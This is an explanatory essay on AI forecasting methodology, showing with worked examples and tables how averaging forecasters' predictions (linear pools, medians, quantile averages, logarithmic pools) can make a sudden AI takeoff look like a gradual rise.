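# How averaging forecasts hides the possibility of a sudden AI takeoff

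## Arrival dates, takeoff speed and what a consensus curve shows

Most forecasts about the future of AI are forecasts of dates, known as "timelines". A forecaster picks a milestone, such as AI that can replace a company's programmers, and estimates when it will arrive. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, defines AGI roughly as AI that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work across many domains. According to the review, expert forecasts of AGI have moved over the past five years from around the middle of the century toward the near term.

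Forecasters still disagree by decades about arrival dates. Getting a single answer from them means combining their forecasts, usually by averaging them or taking the middle one, into a *consensus curve*. Such curves often rise gently. This is poor evidence that the forecasters expect gradual change, because a group in which everyone expects a sudden jump, each at a different date, also produces a gentle rise.

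### When a milestone arrives, and what happens next

The *arrival date* of a milestone is the date on which AI reaches it. Forecasters don't know this date in advance, so they spread probability over the possible years. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, or to much faster economic growth. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes it more loosely as AI going from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". *Takeoff speed* is how long that transition lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. Many people now call a takeoff of a few years "slow".

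Ajeya Cotra separates takeoff speed from arrival date by fixing the date. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, published on Planned Obsolescence, she supposes that in 2028 someone builds AI able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will make in each calendar year. On the view she calls fast, AI improves itself to an extreme level within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable, but over several years, because the need for robots and factories slows the self-improvement. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or to keep its previous pace where it might otherwise have stagnated. People with any of these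 views could agree on the 2028 date and still expect very different amounts of progress in the decade after it.

In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the company Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Largely because of that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast dates earlier. They now expect an AI that makes human AI researchers redundant to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had measured progress toward automating AI research, which leaves open how quickly anything else follows. A sceptic who thinks the later step will stall for lack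 of data from outside AI research learns nothing about that step from METR's estimate. The objection is sound as far as it goes, because evidence that one milestone will arrive sooner does not show that the next will follow it more quickly.

Arrival dates and takeoff speeds are separate questions, though the answers tend to go together. Cotra remarks that people who expect a slower takeoff usually also expect it to start later. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation with two forecasters who disagree about dates mostly because they disagree about speed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives that a 10 to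 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil attributes the difference mainly to their views on whether better AI can keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips. The choice of milestone also shifts both answers. Someone with a modest definition of AGI will name an early date and seem to expect a long takeoff, because more progress remains after the milestone.

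### What "sudden" can mean

People who argue about a sudden takeoff may have any of three things in mind, and one can happen without the others.

A *trend break* is a departure of some measured quantity from its past pattern. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical doubling time of this horizon at around 210 days and the doubling time during 2025 at around 135. At the older pace the horizon grows a little over threefold in a year, and at the newer pace about six and a half times. Yet Greenblatt saw no very large jump from one model to the next. Growth sped up without a discontinuity, which some people would call sudden and others would not. METR more recently estimated that the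 pace at Anthropic had doubled. If that estimate holds, it is a break of the same kind, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

Most definitions of takeoff speed treat a fast takeoff as a *short gap between milestones*. Bostrom's milestones are human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Both are vague, so Tom Davidson chose more precise ones in a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His gap runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The gap can be short without a break in the trend, because capability that is already growing steeply can pass both milestones within a year while staying on a smooth line. Cotra makes a similar point about her fast scenario, in which AI's cognitive abilities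 would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029, even though physical technology would hardly improve at first and would then leap ahead.

A *growth jump* is a sharp rise in the economy's growth rate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on growth that forecasters still use. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, close to the recent norm, doubling takes more than two decades. Even a takeoff that Christiano's test classes as slow would be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had.

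Economic growth can jump without a jump in the underlying technology. *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. In a made-up example, the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. Someone watching only total output would see a sudden jump in growth in the third year, even though the AI part grew at the same rate throughout.

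The best-known dispute about takeoff is over these differences. Christiano expects change to be continuous, though very fast, and the world to be visibly transformed before the most powerful systems exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, expects the economy to stay near its usual trend until an abrupt end. They debated this at length in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano is not certain about speed, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. Someone who expects continuous change can also expect powerful AI to arrive soon. Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year was perhaps one in three if development continued on its current path.

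### Reading a cumulative curve

Forecasts of arrival dates usually appear as a *cumulative curve* (in statistics, a cumulative distribution function), which plots, for each date, the probability that AI has reached the milestone by then. The curve never falls, because a milestone reached by 2030 has also been reached by 2031.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, published a forecast for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI able to replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 (his median) and a 90% chance by 2085. The remaining 10% covers both a later arrival and the possibility that it never arrives.

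This curve climbs 40 percentage points over the five years to mid-2032, or about 8 points a year, then takes more than fifty years to climb the next 40, at less than one point a year. Its height is the probability Lifland gives to an automated coder existing by each date. At the 50% mark, in 2032, he thinks one is as likely to exist as not. On any given day the milestone either has been reached or has not, so the curve's slope doesn't show how gradually it will arrive. A hurried reader could miss this and think the curve shows AI learning to code over two generations, with the job half done in 2032.

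Lifland forecast takeoff speed separately from arrival date. The middle 80% of his probability for the arrival date covered more than half a century, but he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder in under three years, and a 30% chance that it would follow in under one. These forecasts are consistent, because a wide range of possible arrival dates doesn't imply a slow takeoff.

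The steepness of a cumulative curve depends on how confident the forecaster is about the arrival date. If Lifland had learned the exact day the automated coder would arrive, his curve would have jumped from 0 to 100% on that day, even if he had expected the takeoff afterwards to last thirty years. New evidence about dates can steepen the curve or shift it to the left without changing anyone's view of how fast the takeoff will be.

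The slope of a consensus curve therefore reflects uncertainty about the arrival date, and by itself it gives no information about takeoff speed. The slope combines each forecaster's own uncertainty, such as Lifland's range of fifty-odd years, with disagreement between forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil.

### Trajectories and fixed-date forecasts

Some consensus curves show a quantity on the vertical axis instead of a probability, such as economic growth or the share of jobs that AI can do. These are easier to misread because they look like a prediction of how that quantity will change over time.

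A real picture of the future would be a *trajectory*, one complete path of a quantity through time, as predicted by a single forecaster or a single run of a model. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one such path as a story. The group also has a mathematical model, whose main output is the path of AI's ability to automate and speed up AI research. The modellers produce many trajectories by running it with different settings for the quantities they are unsure of. Some runs go from full automation of AI research to superintelligence within months. In others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power. A reader can see whether any given run contains a jump.

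Surveys mostly collect *fixed-date forecasts*, which predict a quantity at one named date and leave open how it moves before and after. For example, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reports panellists' forecasts of AI's impact on human society by 2040. An answer about 2040 is equally consistent with steady change from 2026 onward and with little change until 2038. Asking about 2030 and 2035 as well would add two more data points but would not show the path between them, since each answer may be an average over several possible futures.

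A forecaster who has whole trajectories can use new evidence to narrow them down. When METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace came out, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that agreed with it and looked at where those runs led. Separate averages for 2027, 2030 and 2040 can't be filtered this way, because they don't show which early values belong with which later ones.

### An average of 8%

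Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk, argued in a 2026 column that an average forecast of 8% economic growth can describe a world that nobody expects. Half of a panel might expect growth to stay at 2% while the other half expects 14%. The average is 8%, but everyone on the panel thinks 8% is wrong, and a finance ministry that plans for it has prepared for neither outcome. If those who expect the jump also disagree about the year it will happen, the average rises gradually and looks like a steady acceleration.

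This complaint may be overstated, however. A panel whose members all expect 8% has the same average, and the number summarizes its views fairly. How much averages mislead depends on how many forecasters expect a jump, and many do not. Planned Obsolescence describes people who see AGI as just the next invention that keeps growth in the richest economies at 2%, or adds half a percentage point. If most of a panel thinks this way, the consensus curve is gradual mainly because its members expect gradual change, rather than because averaging hides forecasts of a sudden jump.

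Counting the forecasters who expect a jump would not quite settle the matter, because a forecaster who doubts it will happen can still include it in their average. Suppose someone gives an 85% chance that growth in some future year will be 3% and a 15% chance that it will be an explosive 36%. They do not expect a jump in the ordinary sense, but their mean forecast is about 8%, a growth rate they consider unlikely. Their median forecast is 3%, which does not reflect the possible explosion at all. Erdil, who gives a 10 to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2029, is roughly this type of forecaster.

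To learn what forecasters believe about takeoff speed, surveys need to ask about it directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents a round of questions about how advances in AI research might speed up further research and set off an explosion of capabilities. With the institute's help, METR (2025) ran a pilot survey that asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions.

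## Why an average of jumps is a slope

Suppose five forecasters all expect AI to take over some kind of work overnight, and disagree only about when. They name the first day of 2027, 2029, 2032, 2038 and 2050. If 0 means that people do all of this work and 1 means that AI does all of it, each forecaster's trajectory is a step. Calling forecaster *i*'s date Tᵢ,

fᵢ(t) = 0 before Tᵢ, and fᵢ(t) = 1 from Tᵢ onward.

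To average *n* such forecasts at a time *t*, add up the zeros and ones and divide by *n*. Only forecasters whose date has passed contribute a one, so

M(t) = (number of forecasters with Tᵢ ≤ t) / n.

The average at any time is the share of forecasters whose date has passed. For these five it is 0 until 2027, then 0.2 until 2029, 0.4 until 2032, 0.6 until 2038, 0.8 until 2050, and 1 after that. The average takes 23 years to rise from 0 to 1, although every forecaster expects the change to be instantaneous. In 2035 it is 0.6, which suggests that AI will be doing 60% of the work, but none of the five expects that in any year.

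With five forecasters, the average is a staircase, and an alert reader might guess that it was made from individual jumps. With five hundred, each step is a fifth of a percentage point high, so the average looks like a smooth curve.

Someone who trusts the five forecasters equally should put the probability that the change has happened by 2035 at 60%, which is also the average level of automation they forecast for that year. The average trajectory and the cumulative probability curve for the arrival date are therefore the same line with different labels on the vertical axis. Depending on the label, the line means either that the work is more than half automated in 2035 or that it is probably fully automated but may not be automated at all.

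Averaging probabilities in this way is called a *linear pool*. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a weighted arithmetic mean of the forecasters' distributions, and the result is a *mixture distribution*. For two sources with cumulative curves F₁ and F₂, the pooled curve is ωF₁ + (1 − ω)F₂, where ω is the weight on the first source. The formula applies to both smooth curves and steps.

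Weather forecasters sometimes convert trajectories to dates explicitly. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict the first hard freeze of the autumn, which they defined with Norwegian farmers as a day with a mean temperature below 0°C. They had about 50 runs of a long-range weather model and 11 of a shorter-range one, and each run gave a complete temperature trajectory. They noted the day on which each run first fell below zero and built cumulative curves from those days. Some of the shorter runs ended in mid-November without a freeze, so they counted these as "not yet". A survey of AI forecasters needs the same treatment for anyone who answers "never". If the forecaster who named 2050 had said "never", the average of the five would have stopped rising at 0.8.

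Averaging the temperatures first would have been a mistake because it can hide freezes. If 11 runs each stay at 5°C except for one day at −2°C, on a different date in each run, every run contains a freeze, but the average temperature never drops below about 4.4°C.

### Jumps that take time

An overnight change is an extreme case, and the argument doesn't depend on it. Let g(t) be the path that AI follows if takeoff begins at time 0. A forecaster who expects takeoff to begin at time *s* expects the path g(t − s), the same path moved *s* years later. Let p(s) be the density of dates, meaning the share of forecasters per year who name dates around *s*. The average forecast is then

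M(t) = ∫ g(t − s) p(s) ds.

Mathematicians call this a convolution of g with p. It works like a moving average, because its value at 2035 averages what g would have reached by then under every possible starting date, weighted by how many forecasters name each date. *A deconvolution approach to estimation of a common shape* (Bigot and Gadat, 2008) uses the same formula for noisy measurements of a single pattern that is shifted by a random amount each time. The expected measurement is the pattern convolved with the density of the shifts.

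The formula limits how steep the average can be. Its slope is

M′(t) = ∫ g′(t − s) p(s) ds.

Suppose that g never falls and that it rises by a total of H. Replacing p(s) with its largest value, p_max, can only make the integral bigger, and what remains is p_max times the total rise. So

M′(t) ≤ H × p_max.

For an instant jump of height H, the slope of the average forecast is exactly H × p(t), where p(t) is the density of the forecasters' predicted dates. The slope in 2035 therefore depends only on how many forecasters name 2035 and how high they expect the jump to be. However abrupt the takeoff, the average cannot rise faster than H times the peak of p(t).

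M′ also can't exceed the steepest slope that any individual forecaster expects, because it is a weighted average of those slopes. A steep rise in the average forecast of some quantity, such as growth or the share of work that AI does, is therefore good evidence that at least some forecasters expect a steep rise, but a gentle rise in the average is much weaker evidence that none of them do.

Suppose the forecasters' dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five years, so that about two-thirds of them fall within five years of the mean. The density peaks at 1/(5√(2π)), or about 0.08 per year, so the average of the instant jumps never rises by more than about 8% of the full jump in a year. The average takes about 13 years to go from 10% to 90% of its full height, because those points lie 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

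A longer takeoff changes this curve surprisingly little. If each forecaster expects a rise shaped like a normal cumulative curve, the square of the average curve's duration equals the square of the takeoff's duration plus the square of the duration that the spread of dates would produce alone. All three durations are measured from 10% to 90%. The table gives the result in years.

| Takeoff that every forecaster expects | Average curve, dates spread by 2 years | Average curve, dates spread by 5 years | Average curve, dates spread by 10 years |
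|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.1 | 12.8 | 25.6 |
| 1 year | 5.2 | 12.9 | 25.7 |
| 5 years | 7.2 | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| 10 years | 11.2 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

When forecasters' dates have a standard deviation of five years, an overnight takeoff and a one-year takeoff give average curves whose durations differ by about two weeks. Nobody could tell the curves apart on a chart, though the two takeoffs would leave governments in very different positions. When the standard deviation is only two years, the curve for a ten-year takeoff is clearly different from the curve for an instant one. Averaging hides the speed of takeoff most when forecasters disagree about the date by much more than the time they expect takeoff to last.

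Statisticians who work with curves call this effect *amplitude flattening*. Children's growth is a standard example. *Curve alignment by moments* (2007) plots how growth speeds up and slows down in ten children from a Berkeley study. Their growth spurts began at ages several years apart, so averaging across the children at each age gives a curve with lower peaks and shallower troughs than the individual curves. The average also understates how quickly growth changes during puberty.

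Averaging hides more when the change is temporary. In *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes*, Chabassier, Olivier and colleagues (2026) simulated patients who all lose weight sharply on a drug and then quickly regain it, each at a different time. The average is a long, shallow plateau, which a doctor could easily mistake for modest, lasting weight loss. In real weight records from people starting GLP-1 drugs, a common class of weight-loss medicine, they again found a rebound that averaging had removed. An average of permanent jumps eventually reaches full height, but if forecasters expected AI to cause a boom followed by a slump, at widely varying dates, the average might never come close to the height of the boom.

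Chabassier and colleagues' remedy is to line up the curves before averaging them, then place the resulting shape at a typical time. This requires the individual curves, which can't be recovered from a published average or from a median or average of dates.

### One forecaster is enough

The density p can also be one person's probability distribution over dates, in which case M(t) is that person's expected value at each time. Someone who is sure that takeoff will happen overnight, but unsure of the date, therefore has a smooth expected curve. The arithmetic is the same for this *within-forecaster uncertainty* as for *between-forecaster disagreement*, the spread that arises when people give different distributions.

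Daniel Kokotajlo has a probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord divided this distribution by US presidential term. The chance of arrival was 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. The cumulative probability is therefore 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037.

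If Kokotajlo had also been certain that AI would go from doing none of the experts' work to doing all of it in a day, his expected value for AI's share of the work would have been 28% in January 2029, 63% four years later and 76% four years after that. The curve climbs by about 9 percentage points a year over the first four years and about 3 a year over the next four. This slowdown comes entirely from his putting less probability on the later years, though the curve looks like a forecast that progress itself will slow.

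Kokotajlo told Patel in November 2026 that progress would more likely than not speed up a great deal once AI companies had fully automated their research, but that he was unsure of this. His actual expected curve would therefore average sudden takeoffs with slower ones. The spread of dates alone would have hidden most of the difference between them, since the middle 80% of the distribution Ord used ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

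Ord's own distribution is wider still. It covers the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years ahead. If someone held this distribution and was sure the change would happen overnight, their expected curve would still take 97 years to go from 10% to 90%.

Kokotajlo has published both a sharp trajectory and a broad distribution. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) notes. When the scenario was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. These views are compatible because a forecaster can describe one path in detail while giving it only a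 modest probability. An average over all the paths Kokotajlo considered possible would have been far less dramatic than the published story.

The order in which someone averages matters here too. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* separates three numbers that newspapers had mixed up:

- the most likely arrival year
- the median arrival date
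- the date that the group's model gives when every uncertain setting takes its median value

The last of these comes from a single run, whose trajectory keeps any abrupt change the model produces at those settings. The median arrival date is the middle of the dates from many runs. Averaging the trajectories themselves would instead give a smooth curve, even if every run contained a jump. The single run shows the shape of a takeoff but leaves out the uncertainty about when it happens, so it can't replace the averaged curve, or the averaged curve replace it.

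Sometimes a single forecaster's curve combines several forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update (2026)*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extending three trends: how much AI speeds up programmers, how much revenue the leading AI company earns, and how long a coding task AI can complete. Each forecaster weighted the three methods and combined them in a mixture. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same answer. If they had given 2027, 2032 and 2050, his mixture would have been a slope for the same reason that the average of a divided panel's forecasts is.

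The same update shows that forecasts of dates and of takeoff speed can change separately. The group's forecast dates became slightly earlier, but the forecasters also lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, because they had begun to account for the time it takes to train a new model before a better algorithm has any effect. A reader who saw only the date curves would have missed this second change.

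Ord's figures for Kokotajlo are out of date. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was December 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published the month after Ord's essay, moved the group's medians for the milestone about a year and a half earlier. Lifland and colleagues gave still earlier dates in November. Those dates put 35 to 65% of the probability within about 14 months, so the expected curve for a sudden takeoff would be far steeper than the one Ord's figures imply.

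### What nobody can recover from the average

The trajectories behind a consensus curve generally can't be recovered from it, because very different sets of trajectories can have the same average. For example, three sets of forecasts could all average to exactly the same normal cumulative curve with a standard deviation of five years. In the first, forecasters all expect instant jumps, at dates with that spread. In the second, they agree on the date exactly and expect a gradual rise that takes 13 years to go from 10% to 90%. In the third, the rise takes nearly 8 years and the dates have a standard deviation of four years.

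Knowing the distribution of dates would in principle help recover the original shape from the average. Bigot and Gadat treat this as an inverse problem, one that works back from a result to its cause. Any curve is a sum of waves of different lengths, and averaging over dates shrinks each wave by a factor that depends on the distribution. Dividing each wave by its factor gives the original back. But sharp features depend on the short waves, which shrink the most. With normally distributed dates and a standard deviation of five years, a wave that repeats every ten years shrinks to about 0.7% of its height. Restoring it means multiplying by about 140, which also turns an error of 0.1 percentage points in the average into one of 14 points.

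Bigot and Gadat proved that the faster these factors shrink, the more slowly the best possible estimate improves as the number of curves grows. Their theorem covers factors that shrink in proportion to some power of the wave's frequency. For a normal distribution, the factors shrink faster than any power, so the problem is even harder. A few dozen forecasters would be far too few to recover takeoff speed from the average.

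Publishing each forecaster's answer for each date would solve part of the problem. In the five-forecaster example, the average in 2035 is 0.6. All five might answer 0.6 if they expected a gradual rise, whereas three answer 1 and two answer 0 if they expect jumps. The average is the same in both cases, but a chart of the individual answers would show the difference.

Even a complete distribution for every date can fail to show how likely a sudden jump is. Suppose that AI capability has three levels. Forecasters think it is equally likely to be at level 1 or level 2 in 2030, and equally likely to be at level 2 or level 3 in 2032. These forecasts fit the belief that capability will certainly rise by one level, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3. They also fit the belief that AI will leap to level 3 by 2032 if it is at level 1 in 2030, but will stall if it is at level 2. The chance of a two-level jump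 in two years is zero under the first belief and 50% under the second.

Mixtures of the two also fit, so the fixed-date forecasts are consistent with any probability from 0 to 50% of a two-level jump. More respondents or more careful answers about 2030 and 2032 would not narrow this range. Chabassier and colleagues raise a similar objection to reducing a curve to the distribution of its values. This discards the order of the values in time, so a rising curve and a falling one can have the same distribution.

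The three levels could stand for AI below human level, AI at human level and superintelligence. The forecasts then become two cumulative curves. Human-level AI has a 50% chance of existing by 2030 and is certain by 2032, while superintelligence has no chance of existing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2032. A survey could report these numbers accurately without showing whether its respondents think AI might pass both milestones within two years. If the curves were complete, subtracting the average arrival date for human-level AI from the average for superintelligence would give the average gap, but it would not show whether the gap is always about that long or is sometimes a few weeks and sometimes decades.

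A complete cumulative curve for a single milestone gives the probability of every possible trajectory, because the arrival date fixes the whole trajectory. But with a second milestone, or a quantity that can take more than two values, the curves don't show which earlier outcomes go with which later ones.

One extra survey question can distinguish the two sets of beliefs. In the three-level example, a survey could ask, "If AI is at level 1 in 2030, how likely is it to be at level 3 by 2032?" The answer is 0% under the first set of beliefs and 100% under the second.

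A model that keeps whole trajectories already contains this information. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought that the group's model allowed some takeoffs to last too long, because it left out AI's effects on the design and production of computer chips. He could adjust individual runs only because each one contained both the date of an automated coder and the date when AI outdid top experts. For each run, he picked a maximum takeoff length at random (two, five or ten years, or no limit). If the gap between the two dates was longer than that, he moved the second date earlier.

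Combining forecasts need not destroy any of this. Koliander and colleagues suggest that when all forecasters hold the same view, a reasonable rule for combining them should return that view. A linear pool of whole trajectories meets this standard for jumps, because if every forecaster is certain that a jump will happen at some date, the pool also gives a jump a probability of 100%. The jump disappears only when someone keeps just the mean at each date.

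### Average growth and average output

In every example so far, averaging has softened the jump. With economic forecasts, the result depends on which quantity is averaged. Three forecasters might all expect the economy to grow by 2% a year until AI arrives and by 30% a year afterwards, but expect AI to arrive at the start of 2030, 2035 and 2045 respectively.

The average of their growth forecasts climbs in steps, from 2% before 2030 to about 11% until 2035, about 21% until 2045 and 30% after that. If there were many more forecasters, and their dates were normally distributed with a standard deviation of five years, the steps would merge into a slope. Average growth would rise by at most about 2.2 percentage points in any year, even though every forecaster expected a jump of 28 points.

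The size of the economy behaves very differently. Setting output at the start of 2026 to 1, the forecasters expect the following by the start of 2040:

| AI arrives in | Expected output in 2040 | Share of the three forecasts' total |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 14.9 | 72% |
| 2035 | 4.4 | 21% |
| 2045 | 1.3 | 6% |

The average is 6.9, more than 1.5 times the middle forecast. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from the forecaster who expects AI earliest, because the other two expect much smaller economies. An economy that grew at the panel's average growth rate each year would reach only 4.7 by 2040.

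Average output also keeps much of the suddenness that average growth loses. It is always at least a third of the output the earliest forecaster expects, and an economy growing at 30% a year triples in a little over four years. So once the earliest forecaster's boom has lasted that long, the panel's average is never more than about four years behind it. One extreme forecast can also dominate the average of a much larger panel. If one forecaster in a hundred expected 30% growth from 2030 and the other 99 expected 2% forever, that one forecast would account for half of the panel's average output by about 2049.

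Averaging output levels can therefore create the opposite problem, suggesting an explosion that nearly everyone on the panel rejects. Economists often avoid this by averaging the logarithm of output, which rises in a straight line when growth is constant. In the three-forecaster example, this gives an output of 4.4 in 2040, the same as the middle forecast, and the implied growth again climbs in steps.

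"The panel's expected growth rate" can therefore mean two things. The average of the three forecasters' growth rates for 2039 is 21%. If we average their output levels first and then calculate how fast that average grows during 2039, we get 28%.

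## What different ways of combining forecasts keep and lose

Five forecasts each predict an overnight change, on the first day of 2027, 2029, 2032, 2038 and 2050 respectively. Averaging them at each date produces a 23-year climb, but some other common rules keep the jump. Taking the median puts it in 2032, and averaging the five dates puts it in March 2035. Both rules discard the disagreement about the date, which may matter more than the jump itself to anyone who has to prepare for it.

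### Four rules, five dates

Let Fᵢ(t) be forecaster *i*'s cumulative curve and wᵢ the weight on that forecaster, with the weights adding up to 1. For any number of forecasters, the linear pool is

F(t) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t).

With equal weights, this produces the staircase from the five-forecaster example, with steps of 20 percentage points. Most applications still use it, according to earlier work cited in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026). In *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, Taylor and Meng (2023) describe it as vertical averaging because it averages the heights of the curves at each point on the horizontal axis.

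The *pointwise median* also works vertically, but takes the middle height:

F(t) = median of F₁(t), …, Fₙ(t).

Each of the five curves is always at 0 or 1, so the median stays at 0 until three of the five dates have passed, then jumps to 1 at the start of 2032. The jump doesn't depend on how far before or after 2032 the other dates fall. If the forecaster who named 2050 switched to 2100, or the one who named 2027 switched to tomorrow, the median would not change. If three of the five had answered "never", it would stay at 0 forever, whatever dates the other two gave.

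*Quantile averaging* works horizontally. It takes a probability *u* and averages the dates at which the forecasters' curves reach it:

F⁻¹(u) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ⁻¹(u).

Here Fᵢ⁻¹(u) is the first date by which forecaster *i* gives a probability of at least *u*. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to a 1912 work by the biologist Vincent, so some people call the result a Vincent average. A forecaster who is certain of 2027 gives the same date for a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%. The average of the five dates is therefore 2035.2 at every probability, and the combined curve jumps from 0 to 1 in mid-March 2035, a year that none of the five forecasters named.

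The *logarithmic pool* multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI has reached the milestone by 2035, it is the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds:

p / (1 − p) = Π [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]^wᵢ.

In 2035, three of the five forecasters give a probability of 1 (infinite odds) and two give 0 (zero odds). The product of infinity and zero is undefined, so the rule gives no result at any time between 2027 and 2050. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, avoids the problem by defining the pool only for forecasters who give every outcome a nonzero probability.

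The rules disagree most sharply about the years between the median date and the average date.

| Rule | Combined curve | Probability of arrival by the start of 2034 | If the last forecaster says "never" instead of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Five equal steps from 2027 to 2050 | 60% | Stops at 80% |
| Pointwise median | One jump in 2032 | 100% | Does not change |
| Quantile averaging | One jump in March 2035 | 0% | Never rises |
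| Logarithmic pool | No value between 2027 and 2050 | No value | No value from 2027 onward |

A reader who saw only one of these curves could conclude that AI is certain to arrive by 2034, certain not to, or somewhat more likely to than not, depending on the curve.

The logarithmic pool is usable if the forecasters are not completely certain, but its shape then depends on how confident they are. Suppose each of the five gives a probability of 1% before their date and 99% after it. If we pool their odds separately at each time, the combined probability rises from 1% to 6%, 29%, 71%, 94% and 99%. The largest step, from 29% to 71% in 2032, is more than twice as large as any step in the linear pool. If they give 0.01% and 99.99% instead, the step in 2032 goes from 14% to 86%. As the forecasters approach certainty, the logarithmic pool approaches the pointwise median. The combined curve therefore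 depends heavily on whether forecasters are 99% or 99.99% sure, which few people can say about their own beliefs.

A single forecast of zero has an even stronger effect in a logarithmic pool, because it lets one member of a group veto an outcome. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents this as a virtue. But if a panel were forecasting when AGI will arrive, one forecaster who saw no chance of it before 2040 would force the panel's probability to zero until then, however good the others' evidence was.

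### Forecasters who are unsure of the date

Quantile averaging and the median produce a curve with a jump only if the individual curves have one. Suppose each of the five forecasters is still sure that the change will happen overnight, but has a normal distribution for the date, centered on the year they named, with a standard deviation of five years. The quantile average is then a normal distribution centered on 2035.2 with the same standard deviation, and the pointwise median is the middle forecaster's curve, centered on 2032. Both take about 13 years to rise from 10% to 90%, while the linear pool takes about 26.

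Quantile averaging has removed the disagreement between the forecasters here, but the curve still includes each forecaster's own uncertainty. Its slope is therefore no better a guide to takeoff speed than the slope of one person's curve. Quantile averaging does preserve the typical shape of the forecasters' distributions. Fakoor and colleagues describe the exact condition for this. If all the distributions belong to one family whose members differ only in position and width, such as the normal distributions, the quantile average belongs to that family too.

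Two ways of combining the same forecasts can produce different numbers of peaks. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) combined two predictions of the number of cases in an epidemic. Both were normal distributions, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5. The linear pool has two peaks, near 100 and near 120. The quantile average is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a single peak at 110.

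The linear pool and quantile averaging both have a mean of 110, but they give very different probabilities to values near it. The first prediction gives about a 24% chance of between 105 and 115 cases, and the second about 16%. The linear pool gives 20%, the average of the two. Quantile averaging gives about 50%, much more than either prediction. The logarithmic pool of the two whole distributions would be roughly N(116, 6.3), because it gives more weight to the more confident forecast.

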